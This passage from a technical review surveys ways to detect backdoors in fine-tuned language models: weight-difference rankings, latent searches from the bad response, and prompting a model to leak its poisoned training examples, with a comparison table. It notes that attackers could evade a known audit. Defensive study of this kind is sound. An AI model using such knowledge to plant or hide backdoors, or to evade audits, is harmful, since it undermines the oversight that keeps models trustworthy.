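Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, turned these directions into words. For each layer, they used a matrix to estimate how a small push at that layer changes the model's final activations, then ranked the vocabulary by how much the push favours each word. They tested this and several other methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, in 12 settings including variants. In 11 of the settings, the best method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among its first ten. For example, when a trigger made the model bring up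 whales, "whale" came first, followed by fragments and common words such as "the" and "for".

A simpler method in the same study compares the two models' next-word predictions on clean text. The whale model never mentioned whales on its untriggered test prompts, but "whale" still came first on the list of words that fine-tuning had made more likely. Clean text may therefore weakly activate the direction for a backdoor's behaviour. A difference SAE trained on such text might learn that direction, which would point to whales but not to the trigger.

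Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger itself. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a token, the matrices that read that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token $k$, Khilar took its typical activation $x(k)$ from the clean base model and computed

$$s(k) = \|\Delta W\, x(k)\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{s(k) - \mu(k)}{\tau(k)},$$

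where $\mu(k)$ and $\tau(k)$ are the average and spread of $s(k)$ over comparisons between harmless fine-tuned models. The second step is essential, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect and averages 9 in harmless models, while "ledger" scores 5 but averages 2 with a spread of 0.5. Then "the" has a $z$ of 0 and "ledger" has a $z$ of 6.

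An auditor can search for an unknown trigger with a method that ranks the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The method doesn't require running the suspect model, but it does need about six harmless fine-tuned versions of the base model. In tests on two small models, each with at most about 500 million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

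The method may find unusual words in the training data as readily as it finds triggers. Khilar also trained the models on decoy phrases that had no bad effect, to make the test harder. But "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in two of the decoys as well as in the trigger, so each appeared in more training phrases than any word found only in decoys. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a stricter control for a similar method. They trained models on the same triggered prompts with normal answers, and the trigger ranked just as high in those harmless models. An auditor therefore has to test each candidate word by putting it in a prompt.

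Khilar also restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The weights therefore helped identify the trigger but did not contain all of the backdoor's mechanism. An attacker who knows which comparison an auditor will use may be able to defeat it.

Weight differences could still help an auditor check whether a dictionary is missing something. She can get the directions $u_i$ without any triggered text, so she could search a frozen dictionary for the best approximation to each. A strong $u_i$ that the dictionary can't represent would deserve a closer look. She would need to do the same for harmless fine-tuned models, since ordinary fine-tuning might also write along directions that the dictionary lacks.

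### Working back from the behaviour

An auditor can sometimes guess what a backdoor does but not what triggers it. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers in Llama 3.1 8B from the bad response alone. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, and used ready-made Llama Scope SAEs to interpret what they found.

Their simplest method takes harmless prompts and calculates how much a small push along each latent's direction would raise the probability of the bad response. A stronger method searches for a combination of latents that produces the response. If $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions and $a$ gives the amount of each latent to add, it minimises

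$$\text{loss of the bad response}\,(x + Da) \;+\; \lambda \|a\|_1 .$$

The penalty keeps the combination short enough to read.

The stronger method recovered all three toy triggers. One model refused to answer when a prompt mentioned fruit, and the search found latents for berries, nuts and other fruit. Another gave a fixed reply only when a prompt combined fruit with snow sports, and latents for both were among the top three. For the third, one researcher built the backdoor and a second had to find the trigger knowing only the response. The search returned a short list including latents for astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher tested prompts with different combinations of these topics and worked out that the trigger was astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

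These backdoors were well suited to a clean model's dictionary. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of the model and used an SAE from an earlier layer, where poisoning had changed nothing. The dictionary needed only ordinary latents for fruit and snow. As in the earlier example of chess and recipes, the latents alone did not show that the two topics formed a trigger, but working back from the response does. The replies also contained hints about their triggers, although the simpler method still found fruit when given only "I won't answer".

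The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. The search found directions that made the model warn about bananas, but their top latents had nothing to do with peanuts. The methods also struggled with an ordinary fact in an unmodified model. Given the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request for two moons, the stronger method found no latent for Mars in its top ten, and the simpler one found a latent for Martian minerals at one of three layers. Since the dictionary did contain a relevant latent, this failure came from the search.

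A nonsense phrase would be even harder to identify. If a dictionary has no latent for the trigger's direction, the search can find other ways to produce the response, but it can't identify the trigger. For the Gaperon language switch, the search would probably return latents for French.

### Getting the model to leak its training data

The method in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) needs only the suspect model's files. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them.

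1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. It often writes out training examples, including the trigger.
2. Look for strings that recur across these outputs.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect. A trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and move it away from the model's normal answer.
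4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The method detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output and 5 of 6 backdoored to write vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In one of the code models, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Partial triggers often work too. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An auditor may be able to expose a backdoor without recovering the exact phrase.

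Bullwinkel and colleagues planted all their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, where poisoned examples can make up a large part of a small dataset. A model might be less likely to repeat a few hundred poisoned documents from a huge pretraining corpus. The method also searches for recurring strings, so it is less suited to a trigger such as a topic, which can be expressed in many different ways.

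### Turning a candidate into better training text

Once an auditor has a candidate trigger, she could supply the text her SAE was missing by inserting the candidate into thousands of ordinary prompts, running the suspect model on them and adding the activations to the SAE's training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't take this step, and neither does Khilar. The closest evidence comes from Antoun and colleagues, who already knew the triggers and found that adding many more of them gave much better detectors at layer 15.

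A new latent for the candidate phrase wouldn't confirm that the phrase is a trigger. By the frequency rule, a wide SAE would probably learn a separate latent for any phrase as common as the triggers in the enriched Gaperon data, whether or not the phrase affects the model's behaviour. The auditor should therefore add several harmless phrases to the SAE's training data as often as the candidate, then steer with each resulting latent and compare the model's responses.

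The leaked examples might be more useful than the trigger alone. They often include a full prompt and the backdoored response, so they could stand in for the fine-tuning data that stage-wise diffing requires. If the auditor also has the clean model, she could follow both of Anthropic's paths without seeing the attacker's dataset. But leaked text is likely to be repetitive, and the repeated phrases could produce the kind of false positives that Bricken and colleagues found.

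By this point the auditor can switch the backdoor on and estimate its direction from matched prompts, so she may not need a dictionary to show that the model is compromised. A dictionary could still help her find what else activates that direction. For example, the latents that responded to both Gaperon triggers may represent a general trigger state and not just odd phrases. If so, an auditor who had recovered only one trigger could use them to look for the other.

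The table compares what each method requires with its main result.

| Method | Text with the trigger | Clean model | Other requirements | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise diffing (Bricken and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | A dictionary for the clean model | 12% of the 169 most-changed latents flagged, against 4% at random |
| Stage-wise diffing with crosscoders (*Concept Influence*) | Yes | Yes | The training data to be ranked | 0.912–0.946 for ranking poisoned examples |
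| Difference SAE (Kumar) | Not reported | Yes | Trigger labels to choose the latent | 0.39–0.40, where 0.40 is the maximum |
| Crosscoder (Kumar) | Not reported | Yes | Trigger labels to choose the latent | 0.022 or less, except 0.235 in one case |
| Weight changes read as words (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | No | Yes | None | A word for the behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings |
| Weight changes ranked by token (Khilar) | No | Yes | About six harmless fine-tuned models | Part of the trigger ranked first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |
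| Search from the bad response (Qin and colleagues) | No | No | The response and a ready-made SAE | Three of three toy triggers found; failed in realistic settings |
| Leaked training data (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No | No | None | 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of 6 code backdoors detected |
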